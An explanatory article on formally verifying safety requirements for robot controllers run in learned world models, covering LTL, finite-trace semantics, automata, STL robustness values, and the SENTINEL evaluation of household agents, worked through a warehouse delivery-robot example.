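# Verifying Safety Specifications for Learned World Models with Temporal Logic

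## Learned world models, rollouts and the claims that can be verified

A learned world model is a program, usually a neural network, that predicts what happens next in an environment from the current situation and a machine's action. Researchers train it on recordings of earlier behaviour. It can then stand in for the environment, so engineers can run a robot's control software inside it thousands of times before the robot moves.

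Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about order and time, such as "the robot never comes within half a metre of a person". Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events, into computer science in 1977. In 2004, Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which adds deadlines and numerical thresholds. Engineers call a requirement in either language a specification, and a computer can check any recorded or predicted run against it. Verification with a learned world model ranges from checking a single run to proving that no run of the model can break the specification. Working out what these results imply for the real machine is a separate and harder problem.

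### Controllers, states and observations

*OVERT* (2021), a paper on verifying neural network controllers, introduces the vocabulary with an inverted pendulum. The pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity at one moment. A controller, called a policy in reinforcement learning, is a function that maps the current state to an action, such as a push that keeps the pendulum upright. An update rule maps the state at one step to the state at the next. The controller and pendulum form a closed loop because each action changes the state the controller uses to compute the next action.

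A robot can rarely observe the full state. Its sensors provide a partial observation, such as a camera image or a list of distances, which may not show a worker behind a shelf even though the worker is part of the state. World models therefore often take recent history as input. The network in *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) takes the last 32 observations and actions and outputs a probability distribution over the next observation.

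### What the models predict

*Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides learned world models into those that carry an explicit state from step to step and video models, which generate frames without one. Whether the entries of an explicit state have physical meaning also matters for verification.

The network that Li and colleagues built takes short lists of robot measurements and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the next observation. For ANYmal D, a four-legged robot whose controller acts 50 times a second, they trained the network to predict eight steps ahead, or 0.16 s. During training they fed its own predictions back into it, so that it was trained on the slightly wrong inputs that a long run produces. They then trained controllers in the network over runs of more than a hundred steps. With a model of this kind, a predicate (a statement that is true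 or false at one moment, such as "the distance is at least 0.5 m") can refer directly to an entry of the prediction, provided the model predicts that quantity.

A latent dynamics model compresses each observation into a vector of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that state will change. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Dreamer. Its encoder turns an image into discrete codes, a recurrent network carries memory forward, and a predictor computes the next codes from that memory before any new image arrives. A decoder turns codes back into images, and training penalises poor reconstructions, which favours codes that retain what the image shows. The controller learns from imagined trajectories 16 steps long and works on latent states throughout.

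*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a world model without reconstructing images. It freezes an existing image network, DINOv2, and trains a transformer to predict how DINOv2's features for each image patch will change. The decoder is optional and is there for human viewers. *DreamerNav* applies latent world models to robots that navigate changing indoor spaces, a setting close to a warehouse. But no entry in Dreamer's or DINO-WM's latent state is labelled "distance to the worker", so anyone who wants to check a distance has to build a way to extract it.

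An action-conditioned video model generates the camera frames themselves. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) run robot controllers in such a model, and a vision-language model judges from the resulting video whether the robot succeeded. The evaluation preserved the controllers' ranking, and the video model reproduced arm movements faithfully, but realistic contact with objects remained difficult. *ProWorld* (2026) predicts the robot's own state as well as frames from several cameras, and returns both to the controller at every round.

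### One rollout, step by step

A rollout is one run of a controller inside a world model, from a start state to a fixed horizon. For example, a model of a delivery robot approaching a worker in a warehouse aisle might predict two physical variables at half-second intervals, the robot's speed and its distance from the worker.

The rollout starts from a recorded moment, with the worker 3.0 m away and the robot moving at 1.2 m/s. The controller receives these two numbers and returns a command, here to hold speed. The world model receives the numbers and the command (in practice, recent history too) and returns a probability distribution for the situation half a second later. The computer draws one sample from that distribution, 2.4 m and 1.2 m/s, and this sample takes the place of a sensor reading. The controller computes its next command from it, the model predicts again, and the loop continues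 to the horizon at 2.5 s. After the start no real measurement enters. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes the same loop for video, with generated frames in place of the two numbers. The result is a trajectory:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance (m) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
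| Speed (m/s) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

To meet the safety requirement, the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the worker, and whenever it is closer than 2 m it must slow to 0.5 m/s or less within 1 s.

This trajectory meets both. The smallest distance is 0.9 m. The robot first comes closer than 2 m at 1.0 s and has slowed to 0.4 m/s by 2.0 s, which is right on the deadline at this sampling rate. In the last half second the gap widens by 0.5 m, but a robot at 0.4 m/s covers only 0.2 m in that time, so the worker must have moved as well. The model therefore has to predict the worker's motion as well as the robot's. A second rollout from the same start would draw different samples and could end differently.

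### Three claims that a passing rollout invites

Suppose this rollout passes, and a thousand others with it. It is easy to run together three assertions:

- The controller satisfies the specification inside the model.
- The model's own predictions obey some rule, for example that objects do not vanish.
- The real robot satisfies the specification.

The thousand rollouts are direct evidence only about the controller inside the model. None of the three assertions implies either of the others.

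Predictions can break rules that nobody thought to put in the specification. Mei and colleagues report that video models generate objects that appear, disappear or deform in physically impossible ways. *ProWorld* uses the term "interaction hallucination" for a related fault, in which the robot misses its grasp but the generated video shows a successful lift. If the worker vanishes from the predicted scene at 1.5 s, the controller receives a scene with an empty aisle and speeds up. The distance never falls below 0.5 m because there is no longer a worker to measure it to, so the rollout may well pass, depending on how the software handles a missing worker. Engineers can write the missing rule as a separate temporal formula (a worker in view stays in view until he walks out of the frame) and check it on the same rollouts. A model that satisfies every such rule may still be wrong about the warehouse,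 for instance because its workers step aside sooner than real ones do.

Researchers usually support the claim about the real robot by comparing predicted and real success rates. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) ran six robot controllers through the same 90 sessions each, had GPT-5 judge the generated videos, and found a correlation of 0.983 between the two rates. *ProWorld* reports 0.95 across three controllers and four tasks. Both correlations are high, but only *ProWorld* ran the controllers in a closed loop, where they had to react to generated frames. The six-controller study gave the world model a starting image and the whole sequence of actions in advance.

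A model's predicted success rates can also correlate highly with the true rates and still be consistently biased. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared video models with a conventional simulator, treated as ground truth, over 24 combinations of task, controller and difficulty. The fitted line for the baseline model's predictions was 0.919 times the true success rate plus 0.087, so a controller that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 18%. The baseline overestimated success largely because it rendered failed grasps as completed ones. The paper's own model cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. An error of seven points may be small enough for ranking controllers, but it is far too large to distinguish a controller that endangers a worker in one run in a hundred from one that does so in one run in a thousand.

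Verdicts on single runs appear even less reliable. In *WorldLine* (2026), a network classified runs as successes or failures from the best simulator's videos with a mean accuracy of 74%. The errors include the network's own mistakes in judging the videos.

Such agreement also depends on which controllers were included. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that never appeared in the data drive through it.

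In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) call a latent model faithful if it meets two conditions. Its latent state must preserve the environment's state, and encoding the current state and then applying the model must give the same result as letting the real system take a step under the same action and then encoding the new state. They find that high task reward does not show that a model is faithful. When a model is not faithful, its errors can turn a violation into a pass or a pass into a violation.

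### What testing, statistics and proof conclude

Whichever claim is at issue, the method of checking limits the conclusion. For the controller inside the model the options are these:

| Method | What it examines | Conclusion if no violation turns up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Rollouts that someone selected or generated | These rollouts satisfy the specification |
| Statistical verification | Rollouts drawn at random from a stated distribution | With a stated confidence, the satisfaction probability is at least some number |
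| Exhaustive verification | Every behaviour the model allows from a stated set of start states | No rollout of the model violates the specification |

One rollout that violates the requirement proves that the controller can break it in the model, and engineers can study that rollout and repair the cause. Tests that find no violations prove much less. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that even falsification, which actively searches for violations, guarantees nothing when it finds no counterexample. Model checking, the classical exhaustive method, explores all executions of a finite model and either confirms that the requirement holds or produces a violating trace.

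Statistical verification depends on the stated distribution and confidence level. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. This is weak evidence, because a car that fails independently at an average rate of one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without failure. Reaching 95% confidence would take roughly three million failure-free miles. The paper adds that conditions may change, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

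A world model that predicts distance with a Gaussian gives some probability, however small, to an unsafe distance such as 0.1 m. The claim "no rollout violates the specification" is therefore false for such a model. Exhaustive verification must either bound the noise or prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues give the clearest account of what verification needs. They define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one whose world model, safety specification and verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a proof, a probability bound or a comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect relevant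 to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much.

Their appendix defines this formally. A controller π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what follows. It returns a set because a single distribution can't always be justified. For example, the model can allow the worker to step left, step right or stand still without assigning probabilities to the three options. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of controller and model. For the delivery robot, the natural choice is the satisfaction probability, or the lowest such probability if m allows several distributions. The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a range of values, and the system qualifies if that range lies inside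 a permissible set.

Suppose the warehouse operator requires that a rollout satisfy the safety requirement with probability at least 0.999. A proof that no rollout violates the requirement establishes a probability of 1, which meets the threshold. A statistical estimate might place the probability between 0.995 and 1 at 95% confidence, which is not precise enough without more rollouts. A handful of passing tests barely narrows the range from 0 to 1.

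Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at 9, and they hold that strong guarantees need at least an 8. They grade specifications from 0 to 7, and a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts gets a 4. They grade world models from 0 to 5, and a trained black-box simulator gets a 1, which seems the right grade for Dreamer, DINO-WM and the video generators. A better verifier would not raise the world-model grade, because its guarantee is about m, and it remains in dispute how much such a guarantee is worth outside the model.

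## Linear temporal logic and the order of events

Before a computer can check the warehouse requirement, someone has to write it as a formula. LTL is the simplest language commonly used for this. Its formulas describe which predicates hold at the current step of a trajectory, at the next step, and at some later step.

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic for programs that should never halt, such as operating systems. Earlier methods judged a program by its final output, but an operating system has none, and its users care that it keeps responding to requests. Pnueli thought that attaching an explicit clock time to every event would be more powerful than the task needed, so he kept two operators, G ("always from now on") and F ("now or at some later step"). One of his examples, G(p → F q), means that whenever p is true, q will eventually be true. "Whenever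 the robot is near the worker, it eventually slows down" has this form.

### Syntax and semantics

LTL as researchers use it today adds two operators that Pnueli's paper did not have, X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). A formula is either a predicate p or a combination of smaller formulas φ and ψ: ¬φ (not), φ ∧ ψ (and), X φ, or φ U ψ. The standard semantics assumes an infinite trajectory of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and fixes when a formula holds at step i:

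- p holds at step i if the predicate is true in state sᵢ.
- ¬φ holds if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds if both parts do.
- X φ holds if φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

The other operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for true U φ, G φ stands for ¬F¬φ, φ ∨ ψ (or) stands for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ. A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Here the future includes the present, so F slow holds if the robot is slow now.

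The "until" operator, written U, is easy to misread. The formula stopped U crossed means "the robot stays stopped until the worker has crossed". It fails if the robot moves before the worker has crossed, but it also fails if the worker never crosses. A variant called weak until doesn't require the worker to cross, and some papers use the same symbol for it.

### The warehouse requirement as a formula

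Let "near" mean that the distance is below 2 m and "slow" that the speed is at most 0.5 m/s. The requirement becomes two formulas, G(distance ≥ 0.5 m) and G(near → F slow). The second omits the 1 s deadline, which LTL cannot express directly.

The first formula needs only a look at each distance, and the smallest is 0.9 m. For the second, a computer starts with the innermost parts and works backwards from the last step, because F slow holds at a step if the robot is slow there or if F slow holds one step later:

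| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| slow | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| F slow | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| near → F slow | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The robot is slow at 2.5 s, so F slow holds there and at every earlier step. The implication near → F slow therefore holds at every step, which means G(near → F slow) holds at step 0. At 0 s and 0.5 s the implication would hold whatever the robot did later, because the robot is not yet near. A rollout with a vanished worker can pass in this way.

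This evaluation implicitly treated 2.5 s as the end of the trajectory. The semantics above is defined for infinite trajectories, but every rollout is finite.

### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

How much the missing future matters depends on the formula. Suppose another rollout brings the distance down to 0.4 m at 1.5 s. G(distance ≥ 0.5 m) is then false, whatever happens afterwards. The four states up to 1.5 s are a bad prefix, a finite beginning whose every continuation violates the formula. A property is a safety property if every trajectory that violates it has a bad prefix.

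A liveness property has no bad prefixes, since any finite beginning can still continue in a way that satisfies it. Owicki and Lamport's *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* describes such a property as an assertion that execution eventually reaches some desirable state. F slow is a simple example, because a robot that has driven fast for an hour may still slow down in the next second.

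By this definition G(near → F slow) is also a liveness property, although people in the warehouse would call it a safety rule. No finite rollout can violate it, because the robot could still slow down after the horizon. The formula even allows a robot to pass the worker at 1.2 m/s and brake a minute later. Restoring the deadline makes it a safety property, because a robot that comes near and is still fast 1 s later has produced a bad prefix. This is a strong reason to put a time limit on every "eventually" in a formula checked on rollouts.

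Some formulas combine safety and liveness requirements. For example, `stopped U crossed` requires the robot to stay stopped until the worker has crossed, and it requires the worker to cross eventually. A run has a bad prefix if the robot moves too early, but not if the robot stays stopped and the worker never crosses.

### Formulas on runs that end

One of two common ways to apply LTL to a finite trajectory is to define the logic for finite trajectories from the start, as De Giacomo and Vardi do in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). The syntax stays the same. "φ until ψ" requires ψ to hold by the last step, and X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step.

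On an infinite trajectory, G F slow means that the robot is slow infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trajectory, both G F slow and F G slow mean only that the robot is slow at the last step. G(near → F slow) remains useful because the condition "near" separates G from F.

The "next" operator, X, also causes a problem at the last step of a trajectory. For example, G(slow → X slow) means "once slow, the robot stays slow". The robot in the example trajectory is slow at 2.0 s and 2.5 s, but the formula is false because no step follows 2.5 s. The usual fix is a weak "next", which counts as true at the last step. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, include both versions. They use finite-trace formulas to train a neural network that plans paths, and they note that two earlier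 projects left it unclear whether their trajectories were finite. Partly as a result, the code in one of those projects differed from the published mathematics. Chevallier and colleagues wrote their semantics in the proof assistant Isabelle, proved that their training loss agrees with it, and generated the code from the proved definitions. Their data format, an array indexed by time step, measured quantity and trajectory, would suit rollouts well because one evaluation covers a whole batch, but they define only the weak version of "until".

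The other approach keeps the infinite semantics and allows three verdicts. The verdict is true if every infinite continuation of the rollout satisfies the formula, false if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise. On the example trajectory the two approaches often disagree:

| Formula | Finite-trace verdict | Three-valued verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G(distance ≥ 0.5 m) | true | not yet known |
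| G(distance ≥ 1 m) | false | false |
| F slow | true | true |
| G(near → F slow) | true | not yet known |
| G(slow → X slow) | false | not yet known |

When the verdict can be true, false or inconclusive, a finite rollout can show that G(distance ≥ 0.5 m) is false but never that it is true. For F slow, the only conclusive verdict a rollout can give is true. No rollout, however long, can give a conclusive verdict on G(near → F slow), which also limits what passing rollouts can establish.

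Finite-trace verdicts are easier to count, and they are the right choice when the task ends at the horizon, for instance when the robot parks. If the horizon is only where someone stopped the computation, a "true" for an "always" formula means "no violation so far", and engineers should report it that way.

### From formula to automaton

A program can check a trajectory without storing it by using an automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trajectory one step at a time and moves between states.

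The construction uses the equivalences F φ ≡ φ ∨ X F φ and G φ ≡ φ ∧ X G φ, which split a formula into a part to check now and a part to carry over to the next step. Here R stands for G(near → F slow). If the robot is slow or not near at this step, only R is left to check from the next step on. If it is near and not slow, R ∧ F slow is left to check until a slow step arrives, and then only R is left. These are the only two possible obligations, so two states are enough: Clear, with R left to check, and Waiting, with R ∧ F slow left to check. The rule about half a metre adds a third state, Violated, which is permanent.

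| Current state | Distance below 0.5 m | Otherwise, slow | Otherwise, near | Otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Violated | Clear | Waiting | Clear |
| Waiting | Violated | Clear | Waiting | Waiting |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The automaton starts in Clear and stays there for the steps at 0 s and 0.5 s. It moves to Waiting at 1.0 s, stays there at 1.5 s, and returns to Clear at 2.0 s, where it ends.

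The same automaton works for all the semantics above. On a finite trajectory, the requirement holds if the automaton ends in Clear. With three verdicts, the verdict is false in Violated and "not yet known" in the other two states. On an infinite trajectory, the requirement holds if the automaton is in Clear infinitely often, and an automaton with this acceptance rule is called a Büchi automaton. The verdict on a finite trajectory depends on the horizon. If the rollout had stopped at 1.5 s, the automaton would have ended in Waiting, and the same behaviour would have counted as a failure.

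De Giacomo and Vardi give a general method for building an automaton from a formula over finite trajectories, using the formula's subformulas as states. The number of states grows in proportion to the formula's length, but the automaton may have to follow several states at once, and converting it to an ordinary automaton can make it exponentially larger. This growth is seldom a problem for safety rules of a line or two.

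Writing such checks by hand is risky even for experts. De Giacomo and Vardi also give a regular expression and call it equivalent to "always (ψ implies eventually φ)". As printed, it accepts any trajectory whose last step satisfies φ or does not satisfy ψ. A robot that speeds past the worker and then drives away would pass. The automaton above rejects that run because the run ends in the Waiting state.

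Checking a rollout takes one table lookup per step. Exhaustive verification combines the same kind of automaton with the transitions of the model.

### SENTINEL

*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to household agents driven by foundation models, the large pretrained models behind systems such as ChatGPT. The paper first appeared in October 2025, and a later revision adds GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents act in VirtualHome and AI2-THOR, which are hand-built simulators. The simulator reports whether the oven is on or the candle is near a towel, so the predicates need no extra work to obtain, unlike predicates over a latent state.

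The framework checks an agent at three levels. At the semantic level, a language model translates safety rules from English into LTL, and the software uses Büchi automata to test whether each translation is logically equivalent to a reference formula. At the plan level, the agent writes a list of subgoals for each of 91 long household tasks, and the software checks each list against the LTL rules. At the trajectory level, the agent runs each of 211 tasks five times in AI2-THOR, and the software merges the trajectories into a tree that branches where they diverge.

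Zhan and colleagues check the tree with computation tree logic (CTL), which puts "on all branches" (A) or "on some branch" (E) in front of each temporal operator. AG φ requires φ at every step of every branch. Their implementation uses only A, so for rules of this form it should give the same answer as checking each trajectory separately. Checking the tree is faster because the software evaluates shared beginnings only once. 100 trajectories took 0.82 s as a tree and 18 s one by one. The speedup would be much smaller for rollouts from a world model that samples real-valued states, because two such rollouts hardly ever coincide after the first step.

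| Model | Translations equivalent to the reference (%) | Plans safe and successful (%) | Trajectories safe and successful (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 86.9 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 87.7 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 | 76.3 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5 | 88.8 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 11.1 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 translated the rules best and wrote the best plans, yet only 15% of its trajectories were both safe and successful. Zhan and colleagues attribute the drop largely to low-level action details and to controllers with no built-in safety checks. GPT-5 produced no safe and successful trajectory in 100 attempts across 20 tasks involving a lit candle. In one of them, the navigation software carried the candle past a towel, a hazard on the route that a list of subgoals need not include. The plan and trajectory tests also used different simulators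 and tasks, which may explain part of the drop in the table.

The models had little difficulty translating rules about the order of events. GPT-5 got 99.3% of these rules right (such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off") but only 36.7% of the rules about forbidden states. Conditional prohibitions, such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby", were harder to translate than unconditional ones.

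As a text-only agent, GPT-5 avoided violations in 86.4% of trajectories on short tasks but only 10.3% on long ones. The vision-language model Gemma-3-27B had a safety score of 87.6% on the long tasks but completed only 4.8% of them. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break an "always not" rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

Zhan and colleagues also compared their checker with a language model acting as judge. The judge correctly identified 95% of the safe trajectories but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. When Claude Opus 4.7 used feedback to revise its behaviour, the checker's counterexamples raised the share of safe trajectories by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the judge's comments. The checker's formulas probably also produced the final safety scores, which would tilt this comparison somewhat in the checker's favour.

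SENTINEL follows the finite-trace convention. When a branch ends, an "eventually" or "next" that has not yet been satisfied counts as false, and an "always" that has held so far counts as true. In one of the paper's sample prompts, this convention makes the goal conflict with a safety rule. The goal is that the oven is on, and the rule is that an oven that is on must eventually be off. Every plan that ends in the goal state breaks the rule, even if someone would switch the oven off afterwards.

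Zhan and colleagues state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee, because it examines only sampled trajectories and can miss violations. They also do not attach statistical confidence to the results, arguing that an agent's behaviour varies with the prompt, the temperature setting and the model version. This objection is much weaker if an evaluator holds all three fixed, which is possible at least for a model that runs locally.

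### What LTL cannot express

An LTL formula applies to one trajectory at a time, and a system satisfies it if each of its trajectories does. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains that TLA+, a specification language closely related to LTL, therefore cannot state that something is possible, for example that a game is winnable. For the delivery robot, LTL cannot express "from every position, some continuation reaches the depot", but CTL can, using its "on some branch" operator.

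LTL also cannot express comparisons between runs. Wayne's example is a phone that should never use more power in energy-saving mode than in normal mode for the same sequence of actions. Refuting that claim takes a pair of runs. Similarly, the warehouse robot should keep as far from a worker in dark clothing as from one in a bright vest, all else being equal. Researchers call such requirements hyperproperties. Statistical requirements are also hyperproperties, so LTL cannot express "at least 999 rollouts in 1,000 keep their distance." But an LTL formula can be checked on each rollout, and the fraction of rollouts that satisfy it gives an estimate of the satisfaction probability.

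Pnueli deliberately left aside whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, but LTL can count steps. At two steps per second, G(near → (slow ∨ X slow ∨ X X slow)) gives the robot 1 s to slow down. If an engineer halves the interval between steps, the same formula allows only half a second. A controller that acts 50 times a second needs fifty nested "next" operators to express the original one-second deadline.

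An LTL verdict also does not give the margin by which a rollout satisfies or violates a specification. A rollout that keeps 0.51 m from the worker and one that keeps 2 m both satisfy G(distance ≥ 0.5 m), although a prediction error of two centimetres could reverse the first verdict. Signal temporal logic expresses deadlines in seconds and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a robustness value that measures the margin.

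## Signal temporal logic, deadlines and safety margins

STL keeps the operators of LTL but gives each temporal operator a time window in seconds, and each predicate compares a measured quantity with a threshold. The one-second deadline that took fifty nested "next" operators in LTL is written F[0,1] slow, meaning "slow at some point in the next second", and the formula is the same at any sampling rate.

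### Syntax and time windows

Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, set out Maler and Nickovic's logic for a signal sampled at a finite list of times. The smallest formula is f(s) > c, where f computes a real number from the state s and c is a constant. Larger formulas combine smaller ones, φ and ψ, with "not", "and" and three temporal operators. At a sample with time t:

- G[a,b] φ holds if φ holds at every sample between t + a and t + b.
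- F[a,b] φ holds if φ holds at some sample in that window.
- φ U[a,b] ψ holds if ψ holds at some sample in that window and φ holds at every sample from t + a up to and including that one.

Definitions of "φ until ψ" differ, so a formula can change meaning when copied from one tool to another. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009), for example, does not require φ to hold at the current moment or at the moment when ψ holds.

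In STL the warehouse requirement is

G[0,2.5](distance ≥ 0.5 m) ∧ G[0,1.5](near → F[0,1] slow)

The slowing rule applies only up to 1.5 s because that is the last sample whose one-second window fits in the data. If the rule ran to 2.5 s, a robot that came near at the final sample while driving at 1.2 m/s would violate it, even though it still had a second to brake.

### Computing the robustness value

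Fainekos and Pappas consider the rule that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. They compare two signals that satisfy it, one comfortably and the other so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail. A true-or-false verdict treats the two alike, so they replaced it with a number. They worked in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010) developed the idea for STL.

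The number is the robustness value, written ρ. A computer calculates it from the inside of the formula outwards:

| Formula | Robustness value |
| --- | --- |
| f(s) > c | f(s) − c |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ) in the window |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ) in the window |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each sample in the window, the smaller of ρ(ψ) there and the lowest ρ(φ) so far; then the largest of these results |

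"And" becomes a minimum because a conjunction is only as safe as its least safe part. "Always" also becomes a minimum because it is a conjunction over time. "Or" and "eventually" become maxima because satisfying one option is enough. An implication such as near → F[0,1] slow means "not near, or slow within a second", so its value is also a maximum.

For the rollout in the warehouse aisle, the calculation runs as follows:

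| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| distance − 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| not near: distance − 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| slow: 0.5 − speed | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| F[0,1] slow | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| near → F[0,1] slow | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |

The distance rule's value is the smallest entry in its row, 0.4, which occurs at the closest approach at 2.0 s. For the slowing rule, each entry for F[0,1] slow is the largest "slow" value among that sample and the next two. At 1.0 s these values are −0.5, −0.1 and 0.1, so the entry is 0.1. The implication's value at each of the four samples is the larger of "not near" and F[0,1] slow, and the slowing rule's value is the smallest of those four results, 0.1. The value of the whole requirement is the smaller of 0.4 and 0.1,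 which is 0.1.

### What the value guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of zero is inconclusive, because the calculation gives "distance ≥ 0.5" and "distance > 0.5" the same value.

They also prove that the size of the value, |ρ|, is a safety margin. Any second trajectory with the same sample times that stays closer than |ρ| to the first at every sample gets the same verdict. If every state moves by less than |ρ|, each predicate's value also changes by less than |ρ|. Flipping the signs of these values or taking their minimum or maximum keeps the change below |ρ|. The value of the whole formula therefore changes by less than |ρ| and cannot cross zero.

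This argument holds only if each predicate's value is a signed distance, meaning the distance the state would have to move to reach the threshold. Distance − 0.5 meets this condition. An engineer could also write the rule as distance² − 0.25 ≥ 0, which is true in the same situations. At 0.9 m the new expression equals 0.56, but an error of only 0.5 m would put the robot at 0.4 m and break the rule. The sign still shows whether the rule is satisfied, but the size no longer measures the safety margin. GradSTL accepts any differentiable function in a predicate, so its users have to check for themselves that each predicate's value is a signed distance.

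For the warehouse rollout, the gap between two states can be measured as the larger of their difference in distance, in metres, and their difference in speed, in metres per second. The value 0.1 then guarantees that the verdict will not change as long as every distance is off by less than 0.1 m and every speed by less than 0.1 m/s. This guarantee is cautious, because neither rule would fail even if all the distances were off by up to 0.4 m, as long as the speeds were still off by less than 0.1 m/s.

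The calculation can understate the margin even with a single quantity. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal would have to move by 2 to break this rule, but the calculation gives 1. No signal can violate a rule that requires it to be either at least 0 or at most 0, yet the calculation gives 0 when the signal is at 0. For a satisfied formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always", the calculated value equals the true margin, so the distance rule's 0.4 is exact.

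The guarantee covers errors in the signal values at fixed times. A robustness value does not directly measure how late the robot can be without breaking a rule, because a delay affects it only by changing those signal values. If the robot braked half a second later, its speed at 2.0 s would be 0.6 m/s, and the slowing rule's robustness value would drop from 0.1 to −0.1 even if the distances stayed the same.

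### Metres against metres per second

The robustness of the conjunction was the smaller of 0.4 m and 0.1 m/s, although the two quantities have different units. If the software stored distances in kilometres, the robustness would be 0.0004 and distance would look like the critical quantity. The verdict would not change, but any ranking of rollouts by robustness might.

The remedy is to divide each predicate by a scale for its quantity. For a world model, a sensible scale is the model's typical error. If the model is typically off by 0.2 m in distance and 0.02 m/s in speed, the 0.4 m margin equals two typical errors and the 0.1 m/s margin equals five. The overall value becomes 2, and distance is the tighter constraint, whereas speed looked tighter before scaling. The perturbation theorem still applies if errors are measured in the same scaled units.

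### The worst moment and the gaps between samples

A minimum over time depends only on the worst moment. A robot that passes within 0.9 m of the worker once and a robot that follows him at 0.9 m for an hour both score 0.4 on the distance rule. Conjunction discards more information because it keeps only the lowest score among the rules. The warehouse rollout would still score 0.1 overall if the robot had passed at 0.6 m.

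Averaging the margin over time would distinguish the brief approach from the long one, but it is not sound, because the average can be positive even when the rule is violated. If the distance at 2.0 s were 0.1 m, the average margin over the six samples would still be 1.15 m. It is better to use the minimum for the verdict, record each rule's value separately, and add a rule about duration. For example, G(distance < 1 m → F[0,1](distance ≥ 1 m)) requires the robot to back off to at least 1 m within a second whenever it comes closer than that.

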